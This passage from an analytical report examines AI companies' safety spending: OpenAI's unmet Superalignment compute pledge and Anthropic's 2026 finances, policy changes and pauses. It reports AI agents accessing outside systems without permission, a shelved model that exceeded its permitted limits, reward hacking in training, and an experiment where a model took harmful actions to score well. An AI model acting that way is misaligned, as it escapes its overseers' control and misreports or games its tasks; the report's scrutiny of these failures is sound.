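The words "to date" also fixed the pledge at 20% of the compute OpenAI had in 2023, while its total compute was growing fast. Suppose the company had 100 units of compute in 2023 and tripled its total every year. The table shows two versions of the pledge as a share of each year's compute.

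| Year | Company's compute | Share if the pledge means 20 units every year | Share if it means 5 units every year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 100 | 20% | 5% |
| 2024 | 300 | 6.7% | 1.7% |
| 2025 | 900 | 2.2% | 0.6% |
| 2026 | 2,700 | 0.7% | 0.2% |

Three years after the announcement, 20% of the 2023 stock is about 0.7% of OpenAI's compute. Anyone who thought the company had promised a fifth of all its future compute would expect 540 units in 2026, 27 times as much.

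The assumption of tripling is close to what happened. *A business that scales with the value of intelligence*, by OpenAI's finance chief (Friar, 2026), reports that the company's computing capacity, measured by the electric power it can draw, rose from 0.2 gigawatts in 2023 to 0.6 in 2024 and about 1.9 in 2025. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* says OpenAI has committed about $50 billion to compute in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget.

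Because of this growth, the company gives up a smaller share of its compute if it delays. Suppose it owes 20 units and hands over one unit a year for the first three years. The remaining 17 units would have taken up 17% of its compute in 2023 but take up only 0.6% in 2026. The company can still say that it has kept its promise, but researchers who need the compute early to test their ideas lose years of work.

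The table also shows that the reported 1–2% doesn't prove that OpenAI broke the pledge. In 2024, 1–2% of the company's compute would have been 3–6 units, which is far below 20 units but about what the team would have been due if the pledge meant 5 units a year. If OpenAI planned to provide most of the compute in the fourth year, nobody could show before July 2027 that it had failed.

The quality of the chips also matters. Suppose a company has 50 old chips and 50 new ones, and a new chip does three times as much work. If it gives a team 20 old chips, the team has 20% of the company's chips but only 10% of its computing power. OpenAI did not specify in its pledge whether the 20% was a share of chips or of computing power.

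### How OpenAI describes the pledge

Five US senators wrote to Altman in July 2024 to ask whether OpenAI would honour its commitment, and if not, what percentage of its compute went to safety research. Their letter, published by the U.S. Senate (2024), described the promise as 20% of the company's "computing resources", without mentioning that OpenAI had based the figure on its 2023 stock of compute.

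OpenAI replied that it was still upholding the commitment and would do so over multiple years, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says ‘Dedicated’ to Safety in Letter to US Lawmakers* (2024). OpenAI wrote that it had always intended the compute for safety work across the company rather than for one team. It did not say how much compute it had provided.

The original announcement partly supports this. In it, OpenAI assigned the compute to the problem of superintelligence alignment, called the new team its "chief basic research bet", and said it expected many teams to contribute. So Kahn's finding that the team did not get 20% doesn't settle whether the company as a whole spent 20% on the problem.

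But the letter to the senators also broadened the pledge from superintelligence alignment to AI safety in general, a much larger category that could include testing a chatbot for offensive answers before release. OpenAI would have done much of this work anyway, because customers and regulators expect it. The company could therefore meet its target without doing any more research on future systems.

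### Why the team got so little

Friar puts OpenAI's annualised revenue at $2 billion in 2023 and $6 billion in 2024. The company was still losing money, so growing sales did not mean it had cash to spare. But the shortage the sources describe is of chips, and Friar calls compute "the scarcest resource in AI". Hong and colleagues' model of how companies divide limited cash also applies to limited chips, so a company can leave its alignment research short of compute even while sales are growing rapidly.

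In both 2023 and 2024, OpenAI had about $10 billion of annualised revenue per gigawatt of computing capacity. At that average rate, a fifth of its 2023 capacity corresponded to $400 million of revenue a year. Using those chips for alignment could have cost much less or much more, since many of them were not serving customers. Still, Friar says that more compute would have brought in customers and revenue faster, which suggests that managers thought it was expensive to divert chips to alignment.

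According to the New Yorker, the researchers believed that OpenAI was reserving its better chips for activities that made money, though OpenAI disputes this. Epoch AI estimates that nearly three-quarters of OpenAI's compute spending in 2024 went to research and training, and only about a quarter to serving users. So the team was probably competing for compute mainly with the development of the next models, which OpenAI needed to stay ahead of other AI companies.

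OpenAI has not released figures on how often it refused other research teams' requests for extra compute. Those figures would help show whether the Superalignment team suffered from a general shortage, with most requests from all teams refused, or was refused much more often than others because managers gave alignment a low priority. Even a general shortage would not fully excuse the company, because the purpose of setting aside a share in advance is to protect it when others want the same chips.

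The team also lost its most powerful supporter, Sutskever, who was on OpenAI's board and voted to dismiss Altman in November 2023. Altman returned within days after the staff rebelled, and Sutskever left the board and never came back to work. Kahn's sources said that nobody else on the team had enough influence to secure its compute. Five of them said that the shortage got worse after November, but another said that the team had been short of compute from the start. Both accounts could be true, in which case Sutskever's absence explains only why the shortage got worse.

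The budget depended on one person, which suggests that the pledge had little force inside the company. Bansal and colleagues found that routines can protect responsibility programmes, but OpenAI's routine for distributing compute did not set aside the pledged share before other teams claimed theirs.

OpenAI's leaders may also have doubted that the research was worth so much compute. After Leike resigned, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, wrote that safety required "a very tight feedback loop" and rigorous testing. Kahn describes this as a shift towards testing models under development and away from theoretical work on future ones. A reasonable argument for that view is that researchers can learn more from faults they can observe than from guesses about systems that don't exist, and a company with limited compute has to choose between the two.

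Some alignment researchers have since become less worried about future systems. Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* quotes Adrià Garriga-Alonso, who left his safety job because he saw "no point" in more speculative work. He argues that companies can correct mistakes as models gradually improve. The article warns that some of the biggest problems remain unsolved. These later opinions can't show what OpenAI's leaders thought in 2023. Doubts about the research would be a good reason to revise the pledge publicly, but OpenAI continued to say it was keeping its promise.

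Alternatively, the company may never have planned to deliver the full amount. The New Yorker reported that when Leike complained about the shortage to Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, she told him that the commitment had never been realistic. Leike also said that the team had been "a pretty effective retention tool". If both accounts are accurate, the announcement helped OpenAI keep employees who cared about safety before it had provided the compute. Concern for its reputation gave OpenAI much less reason to provide the compute than to promise it, because outsiders could see the announcement but not the allocations.

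Competition for chips is the most likely main cause of the shortfall, because it fits the refusals from the start, Friar's comments on scarcity and the company's rapid growth. The pledge's vague wording made the shortfall easy to sustain, and Sutskever's absence probably made it worse. The evidence can't show whether OpenAI's leaders made the promise sincerely and later found it too expensive, or knew from the beginning that they wouldn't keep it.

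### The teams and researchers that left

OpenAI did not dismiss the 25 members of the Superalignment team, and its research organisation absorbed their work, as Palazzolo reported. Most of those who left resigned. In *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024), Daniel Kokotajlo, a former governance researcher at the company, said that about 30 people there had worked on the long-term safety of very capable AI and only about 16 remained by August 2024. He described those who left as "individually giving up".

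His figures imply a fall of nearly half within a year, but they are one person's estimate, and he had left the company in April. He also said that some of those who stayed had moved to teams where they could do similar research. Outsiders could no longer follow the work by watching a single team, as was also the case after Microsoft and Meta moved ethics specialists into product groups.

OpenAI later broke up other teams with related duties. In October 2024 it disbanded its AGI Readiness team, which had advised on how prepared the company and society were for AI that could match people at most work. In February 2026 it dissolved its Mission Alignment team after 16 months, according to Intelligibberish's *Sam Altman Hands Off AI Safety to Build Data Centers* (2026). That team had six members and worked on putting safety principles into daily practice, so its closure is weak evidence of how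 much OpenAI spends on technical alignment research.

Employees who resign can warn the public about a cut that the company would not report, but OpenAI's contracts made this risky. Departing employees had to sign agreements that let the company take back their shares if they criticised it, and Kahn's sources stayed anonymous partly because they feared losing theirs. Altman said OpenAI had never used the clause and that he was embarrassed by it. In its letter to the senators, the company promised not to enforce these agreements except where both sides had agreed not to criticise each other.

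Alignment work can continue elsewhere after a team at one company collapses. Leike moved to Anthropic, where he now leads an alignment research team. Competition for researchers can therefore preserve some of the work lost to competition for chips, as long as a rival hires the researchers and gives them enough compute.

### What outsiders can measure

Headcount, the simplest measure of an alignment budget, would have missed the main problem at OpenAI, which was a shortage of compute. The Superalignment team still had about 25 people when the company closed it. Headcount also depends on whom a company includes, since someone who tests today's chatbot and someone who studies future systems may both have "safety" in their job title.

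Published research shows that people are working on a subject, but not what resources they have. The team released its best-known experiments in December 2023, when, according to at least one source, it was already short of compute. Papers also come out months after the work is done, so a company could cut a team's compute and still publish steadily for a while. Companies may also keep some useful research secret, which would make their budgets look smaller than they are.

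Figures for compute are more informative, but companies disclose only totals. Friar's numbers cover all of OpenAI's compute use. Epoch AI separates research and training from serving users, but can't tell how much of the research concerned alignment.

In August 2026 OpenAI said that a new system for monitoring its most capable models would add about 20% to the computing needed for the activity it monitors. Xataka's *Qué significa que las empresas de IA estén teniendo problemas de alineación* points out that this is not 20% of the company's chips or budget. If the system monitored a tenth of OpenAI's computing, for example, it would add only 2% to the total. The figure is also not an alignment budget, because monitoring is a precaution for existing models, and spending on it could grow while research on future ones shrinks.

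The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from AI, publishes an independent AI Safety Index that grades leading companies on their safety practices. As with the KLD ratings, a company could keep its grade while giving its safety researchers less compute.

Outsiders are gaining more access to the companies, but not yet to their budgets. OpenAI agreed in November 2026 to let four research groups work with its staff and internal systems, according to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, but their first task is to assess its models and safeguards. Agreements with the attorneys general of California and Delaware also require OpenAI to publish a yearly report on its mission. Not For Private Gain (2026) has asked for that report to give specific figures for the resources of the board committee that oversees safety. Those figures would be useful but would not cover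 alignment research.

### The proposal to spend a third on safety

In *Managing Extreme AI Risks amid Rapid Progress* (2024), Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and other researchers called on major technology companies and public funders to devote at least a third of their AI research and development budgets to safety and ethical use, a much larger commitment than OpenAI's.

A third of OpenAI's research and training compute in 2024 would have been worth about $1.7 billion, based on Epoch AI's estimate. That is 12 to 25 times the $70–140 million implied by the Superalignment team's reported share. The real gap was smaller, because the proposal covers a much wider range of work than aligning superintelligence, and other teams at OpenAI also worked on safety.

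A share of each year's budget has a clear advantage over a share of the 2023 compute stock because it grows with the company. But like Google's plan to spend 1% of its profits, it would not protect the level of spending in a downturn. A company could guard against that by adding a minimum amount that does not depend on its total budget.

The proposal would also require deciding what counts as safety, a difficulty that OpenAI's letter to the senators illustrates. Some alignment research also improves the product, so a company could reach a third largely by relabelling product development as safety work. An auditor could check the claim against the company's quarterly compute allocations, but only if the company had defined in advance which experiments counted.

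## Safety commitments and resources at Anthropic and OpenAI in 2026

OpenAI's Superalignment team ran short of compute while the company's sales were growing quickly. Sales kept growing in 2026 at both OpenAI and its main rival, Anthropic, so no downturn has yet tested either company's alignment budget. But 2026 does show how they treated safety when they had plenty of money and a close competitor. In February Anthropic withdrew a promise to stop work if its safeguards were inadequate, but both companies later paused training because of safety failures. Most of the extra effort Anthropic described went into security, monitoring and fixing its current models.

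### Revenue, losses and cash

OpenAI's revenue rose from $3.7 billion in 2024 to $13.07 billion in 2025, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it* (2026). The company expects revenue of $35 billion in 2026 and $105 billion in 2027, according to Dina's *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’* (2026). But it expects to spend $45 billion more cash than it takes in during 2026, about 80% more than it previously forecast, and another $40 billion in 2027. The news site The Information reported these forecasts, citing unnamed people familiar with the company's finances. OpenAI did not immediately respond to Reuters' questions about them, according to CNA's *OpenAI expects cash burn to surge to $45 billion in 2026* (2026).

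Anthropic's revenue figures are more reliable because the company had to file them before going public. It took in $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026, up from $2.5 billion a year earlier (Moran, 2026, *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street*). The filing also shows a net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of the year, but $72.4 billion of that was an accounting charge (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*). In the same six months, Anthropic's operations brought in $3.9 billion more cash than they used.

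| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue, July–September 2026 | $10 billion | About $17 billion |
| Operating loss, same quarter | About $13.5 billion | $567 million |
| Cash in reserve | Over $100 billion at the end of September | About $131 billion before its share sale |

Both operating losses come from a Financial Times report that Dina summarises. OpenAI's reserve figure comes from Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI revoit ses chiffres à la hausse* (2026), and Anthropic's comes from *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), a close reading of the filing by Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi. Anthropic then received about $79.4 billion from its share sale in November, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*.

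OpenAI depends much more on new money from investors. Tom's Hardware reports that OpenAI cut its fundraising target from $30 billion to $20 billion and had raised only about $15 billion. The $5 billion shortfall equals about six weeks of the company's cash use in 2026, so it doesn't threaten the company by itself.

Slower revenue growth would be more serious. OpenAI forecasts that its revenue will triple in 2027. If revenue only doubled, to $70 billion, and the company spent as much as planned, it would use $75 billion of cash that year, most of its reserve, instead of $40 billion.

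Investors had become more cautious by late 2026. *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test* describes a worldwide fall in AI and technology shares, as investors began to doubt that spending on data centres would pay off quickly. Anthropic's market value fell from about $2 trillion when its shares began trading to $1.4 trillion by early December, according to Moran and Dina. The drop did not reduce the cash Anthropic had already raised from selling shares, but further sales would raise less.

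### What a shortage of money would reach first

Anthropic has promised much of its future income to the companies that supply its computing. According to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO*, the company has committed more than $500 billion to six partners over a decade, and many parts of these agreements can't be cancelled or require payment even for unused capacity. The Indian Express cites a New York Times estimate of up to $807 billion, though some of that depends on conditions such as how much capacity the suppliers deliver. Even $500 billion averages $50 billion a year, about 75% of Anthropic's annualized third-quarter revenue.

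A company that can't reduce its computing bill has to save money elsewhere. It could stop hiring, stop signing new contracts or end projects that bring in no income, such as research on future systems. Hong and colleagues' model of limited cash predicts similar cuts, but fixed contracts would make the cuts to other spending deeper.

The effect on compute for alignment research would depend on why money was short. If investors stopped funding a company whose customers still wanted more of its product, every chip used for an alignment experiment could be serving paying customers instead. If customers left, the company would have idle chips that it had already paid for and that alignment researchers could use.

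Suppose a company has contracts for 100 units of compute and uses 60 to serve customers, 37 to develop new models and 3 for alignment research. If customer demand falls by a third, 20 units become available. The company could use 3 of them to double its alignment compute and pay almost nothing extra. But it might prefer to train its next model faster, and the added compute would be of little use for alignment if the company had also dismissed the researchers. A slump in sales might therefore threaten alignment staff more than alignment compute, while a failed funding round during a boom could threaten the compute more than the staff.

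Anthropic's sources of money could also fail at the same time. Amazon and Google supply its computing power and are among its largest shareholders. Nearly half of its revenue comes through online marketplaces run by those two companies and Microsoft, according to Nolan. A general loss of confidence in AI could reduce both what all three invest in Anthropic and what their customers spend on its models.

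Public shareholders have little power to make Anthropic cut its safety spending. Its seven founders jointly control 50.1% of the votes on key matters, and the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026) criticizes this arrangement because public investors will have no voice in how the company is run. Cheng and colleagues found that responsibility ratings fell when shareholders gained more control, so the founders' control may protect alignment research from impatient investors. But it also makes the research depend on seven people, as the Superalignment team depended on Ilya Sutskever.

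Lenders could gain influence that shareholders lack. Dina reports that both companies plan to borrow to pay for their growth, and that OpenAI has no rating from the main credit agencies, which makes its borrowing expensive. If either company broke the terms of a loan, its lenders might be able to demand cost cuts, as lenders did at the firms that broke loan terms and then became less safe places to work.

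### The pledge that Anthropic dropped

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is its plan for managing catastrophic risks from its models. The first version, from September 2023, defined levels of AI capability and the safeguards each would need. Anthropic described it as a commitment not to train or release dangerous models without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, compares it with the version that replaced it on 24 February 2026.

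| | Old policy | New policy |
|---|---|---|
| If safeguards are inadequate | Anthropic would pause development and release, with an exception if rivals had weaker safeguards | No pledge to pause |
| Safeguards for future models | Set out for two levels beyond current capabilities | Set out for the next level only |
| Security against theft by foreign governments | Anthropic's own commitment | A recommendation to the whole industry |
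| AI that can do an entry-level researcher's job | Anthropic would explain how it had made the risks acceptable | No such commitment; a higher threshold applies |
| Public reporting | Reports on individual models | Also a report on overall risk every three to six months and a list of safety goals |

Anthropic kept its existing safeguards and promised to match a competitor's better ones if it could do so at a similar cost. It will also raise its standard if it has a clear lead. The old policy started from a higher standard, which Anthropic could lower if rivals did less.

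Its main reason was that the risk depends on what every leading AI company does, so one company pausing alone may achieve little. Suppose a careful company adds 1 percentage point to the yearly chance of a catastrophe and each of its four rivals adds 2, for a total of 9. If the careful company pauses, the total falls to 8. But if the rivals take its customers and use the money to move faster, each might add 2.5 points, raising the total to 10.

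Nobody can measure how rivals would respond, so outsiders can't check whether a pause would help or do harm. Any company that thinks it is more careful than its competitors could also make the same argument. Still, alignment research is important to Anthropic's case for competing at all, because the company argued that falling behind would leave it unable to do safety research. Cutting that research would make the argument much harder to defend.

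Anthropic also rewrote the policy because the old version discouraged honesty. Declaring that a model had reached a dangerous level could trigger expensive safeguards or a pause, so the company had an incentive to decide that the model fell just short. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, adds in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy and had warned that it might do so if rivals made no similar commitments. He accepts that readers could easily have thought the policy was more binding than it was.

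A LessWrong commenter on Karnofsky's post quoted an earlier description of responsible scaling policies, which promised to delay AI development "if needed". The commenter thought it would be odd if this had meant delaying only when other companies did too. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objects that Anthropic had changed its requirements before when they were inconvenient. He argues that it is now giving up on hard commitments and relying on arguments that it finds reasonable itself.

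Williams and Freund were also critical at first but became more favourable. They had never thought a pause was likely, and they prefer an honest policy to a promise the company wouldn't keep. But they point out that Anthropic sets its own safety goals and judges its own progress, with independent review only in narrow circumstances. They also worry that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies without reporting more about their risks.

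They suggested that Anthropic could have promised a minimum number of staff or a minimum investment for its safety goals, whatever its competitors did. Anthropic might lose the lead if it matched a rival's safeguards or paused alone, but they expected extra commitments of this kind to be relatively cheap.

Dropping the pledge may have weakened a commercial reason for safety research, though it did not cut any budget. Suppose a pause would cost a company $300 million, and research could lower the chance of needing one from 50% to 25%. The research would be worth $75 million to the company, even if no customer wanted it. Without a pledge to pause, that part of its value disappears unless regulators or customers would force a pause anyway. Xu and Kim's results on pollution and lax enforcement are consistent with this.

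The old pledge made an exception for rivals' conduct, so it was probably a weaker incentive than this example suggests. Much of the work it encouraged would have been security against theft and protection against misuse rather than alignment research. The part most likely to create demand for such research was Anthropic's promise to explain how it had dealt with the risks of AI that could do a researcher's job. Anthropic now recommends something similar for the whole industry, but at a higher level of capability.

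The new risk reports have revealed problems that outsiders could not have found. In August Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low". In the same report, it disclosed that filters meant to block help with biological weapons had been off for eleven months in contractors' chats with its models, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The disclosure supports the case for transparency, but it also shows that a company can have a safeguard in its policy and fail to apply it everywhere.

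### Pauses, a delayed model and a shelved release

In mid-2026, AI agents from Anthropic and OpenAI accessed outside computer systems without permission. OpenAI then paused some training of its newest models for two weeks and delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August, as it reported in *Path to Astra* (2026). After another incident in September, it paused training again and said it would resume only when it was confident in its additional safeguards.

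OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model planned for public release in October. Reuters reported, citing The Wall Street Journal, that the model had not reliably stayed within its permitted limits in internal tests. Giving up a release is more convincing evidence of caution than a public promise, since OpenAI was short of investors and had a rival with higher sales. But OpenAI also had a commercial reason to shelve the model, because few businesses would want one that exceeds its permissions.

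Anthropic described its response in a 31 August post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). It had suspended outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models and, briefly, its own tests. It had also paused, for several weeks, some reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for completing tasks. By the end of August, both kinds of test and most of the training had resumed with new monitoring, but some high-risk training was still waiting for manual review.

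Anthropic made its largest reported transfer of staff before these events became public. In early April, its security team began a company-wide effort to strengthen the company's defences, partly because its newest models were valuable enough to attract well-funded attackers. About 150 product engineers moved to security, reliability and privacy, and some researchers moved from model development to safeguards and security. Product teams stopped work on most new features. Each team had to meet strict conditions before returning to its usual work, and most had done so by early summer.

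Those 150 engineers equal about 3% of the 5,300 people Anthropic employed in September. If they stayed for three months on average, they contributed about 38 person-years of work. The effort was substantial but temporary, and it was aimed mainly at other threats. Anthropic acknowledges in the post that its monitoring had largely missed evaluations, especially those run by outside partners, which is where the failures occurred. The earliest happened in April, the month the effort began.

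Anthropic found the failures only after OpenAI, a competitor, disclosed its own, which gave Anthropic a reason to look for the same fault. In a letter to Anthropic, the office of US Representative Casar pointed out that the first incident had gone unnoticed for about three months, and that the company began checking its records two days after OpenAI's disclosure.

Anthropic also delayed the first and largest stage of training for a new model by more than a month, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO*. It did so to protect the model from theft, not to improve its alignment. The company warned investors that pauses in training could delay revenue and leave it behind its competitors.

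Anthropic paused some of its work several times in the year it dropped its pledge to pause. This fits Williams and Freund's view that the old promise was a poor guide to what the company would do. However, the pauses were short, most dealt with faults engineers could identify and fix, and Anthropic had plenty of cash. The pauses are therefore weak evidence that it would stop for a year over a problem nobody knew how to solve.

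It's also hard to tell what the pauses cost. Anthropic's revenue grew by about 45% between the second and third quarters, which Mowshowitz calls slow for the company. He attributes the slowdown to customers' dissatisfaction with some of its models, concerns about data retention and perhaps the time of year, rather than to lost training time.

### How much reached alignment research

Since the start of the year, Anthropic had been spending more on an alignment problem called reward hacking, in which a model learns to earn the reward in training without doing the task. In February the company threw away three days of training on Mythos Preview, one of its most capable models, after seeing signs of reward hacking. By spring, Anthropic was creating training tasks faster than its reviewers could check them.

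In April it stopped all changes to these tasks for about a month and rebuilt the system that managed them. The reviewers found problems in more than 10% of the tasks and fixed those tasks before putting them back. This was alignment work in the ordinary sense, because it made models more likely to do what their developers intended. It also improved the product, since customers don't want software that reports unfinished work as finished.

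| Effort at Anthropic in 2026 | Main purpose | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| Discarding and repeating training, February | Alignment of a model in development | Three days of training |
| Rebuilding the training system, April | Alignment of models in development | About a month |
| Moving engineers and researchers, from April | Security, reliability and privacy | Most teams finished by early summer |
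| Delaying a new model | Protection against theft | Over a month |
| Pausing tests and training, after July | Containment and monitoring | Several weeks; longer for some training |
| Adding tests and alignment training, after July | Alignment of current and upcoming models | Continuing |

The only staff transfer with a published number was for security and monitoring, as were several of the longest interruptions. The table lists no separate budget for research on systems far more capable than today's. Some researchers moved from model development to safeguards and security. Anthropic said the April effort took priority over other work, including research, where necessary. That could have interrupted long-term alignment projects, although the company did not say that it had.

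The incidents did lead to new research on why models misbehave. Anthropic trained a model on 80 real training tasks that it knew were vulnerable to reward hacking. In simulations, the model was willing to take harmful actions to get a high score, while the same model before that training and several public models did not misbehave as much. The experiment suggests that faulty training tasks can cause serious misalignment, and it could help researchers prevent the problem in later models. Anthropic suspects that faulty tasks caused the actual incidents, but the experiment doesn't show that they did.

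In a later assessment of the incidents, Anthropic admitted that its pre-release checks had not revealed misalignment this severe. It added tests for the behaviour it had missed and said it was expanding its alignment training. Tests for a known failure are useful but may not reveal a different one. Anthropic described the work as "unsettled science".

The company also continued research that could matter more for future systems. In one project, Anthropic had Claude develop methods for correcting alignment failures in models, much as the Superalignment team had planned. The failures were narrower than those in real products, and the researchers didn't check whether the improvements would survive extensive further training. They planned to continue the work on models closer to commercial ones. Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* lists other projects from before the incidents, including an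 automated system for correcting unsafe behaviour, published in March.

Like the Superalignment team's papers, these projects show that research continued, but not whether it received more people or compute. Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of public safety goals, has the same limitation. In it, Anthropic names alignment, along with security, safeguards and policy, as an area that needs rapid improvement, but Williams and Freund note that the goals are not firm commitments.

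The pauses made it possible to give alignment researchers more compute, because chips that would have trained new models were temporarily free. Anthropic's August post describes new monitoring and safer test environments but does not mention reassigning chips to alignment research. The extra compute OpenAI announced in August was also for monitoring.

There is a good argument for dealing with containment first, because a company can seal a test environment or add a monitor within weeks, while research on why models cause harm may take years. Researchers can also learn from real failures, as the experiment with 80 tasks shows. But if every new incident brings another urgent repair, engineers may never get back to the slower work. Anthropic guarded against a related problem by setting strict conditions for ending the April effort, which made clear when teams could return to their usual jobs,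 but those jobs were mostly product development.

### Reasons to keep the research going

Anthropic's business plan gives it a practical reason to study future systems. Mowshowitz interprets the filing to mean that the company expects to lose to its rivals unless AI can increasingly improve AI. Anthropic also warned investors that using AI to speed up its own research could advance its models' capabilities faster than it can develop safety and alignment measures. If that happened, a flat alignment budget would not be enough.

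The incidents made the cost of falling behind more visible. Alignment research that prevents another failure may also prevent a delayed model and lost revenue. This gives companies a financial reason to fund more alignment research than customers ask for, though mainly work that could prevent failures in the near term.

Staff could also object to cuts. According to Nolan, Anthropic warned in the filing that many employees had joined for its safety mission and might leave if they believed the company was not living up to it. In September Jacob Coxon, who worked on training new models, resigned and accused Anthropic and OpenAI of acting irresponsibly. State of AI's *Anthropic Spent Five Years Warning That AI Could Kill Us* reports that the head of Anthropic's alignment science team agreed with him the next day. One resignation doesn't show that staff can protect a budget, but managers may find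 it harder to dismiss criticism from a team leader who has stayed.

Anthropic is known for safety, so its reputation would suffer if people learned that it had neglected alignment research. But it also told investors that its position on safety could lead to political backlash or unusually harsh regulation, according to *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026). It had already clashed with the Pentagon that year over military use of its models. The conduct that Anthropic's staff most admire may therefore hurt its reputation with some officials.

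Enforcing rules on customers can also reduce revenue. Anthropic estimated that 5–7% of its revenue in 2026 came from customers it later found to be breaking its usage policies. That share of nine months' revenue is roughly $1.7–2.3 billion. The company could afford to lose this income while sales were growing, but in a downturn managers would have a reason to look less hard for violations.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has argued for more time as well as more money, writing in a September essay that slowing AI development by even a year or two, and using the time for alignment research, could greatly reduce the risk. But Mowshowitz reads the filing to mean that Anthropic won't slow down on its own, apart from letting outside evaluators work inside the company. The benefit would also depend on how companies used the time, since a slowdown spent only on security would do little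 for alignment.

On the day Anthropic's shares began trading, Amodei promised to keep investing in alignment research and in interpretability, the study of how models work internally. He said the company would take as long as necessary to be confident that its models were safe, and would not give in to business or political pressure. This sounds much like the pledge Anthropic had dropped nine months earlier. He announced no minimum budget and no test for deciding when to stop. He made the promise just after the company raised more money than in any previous share sale.
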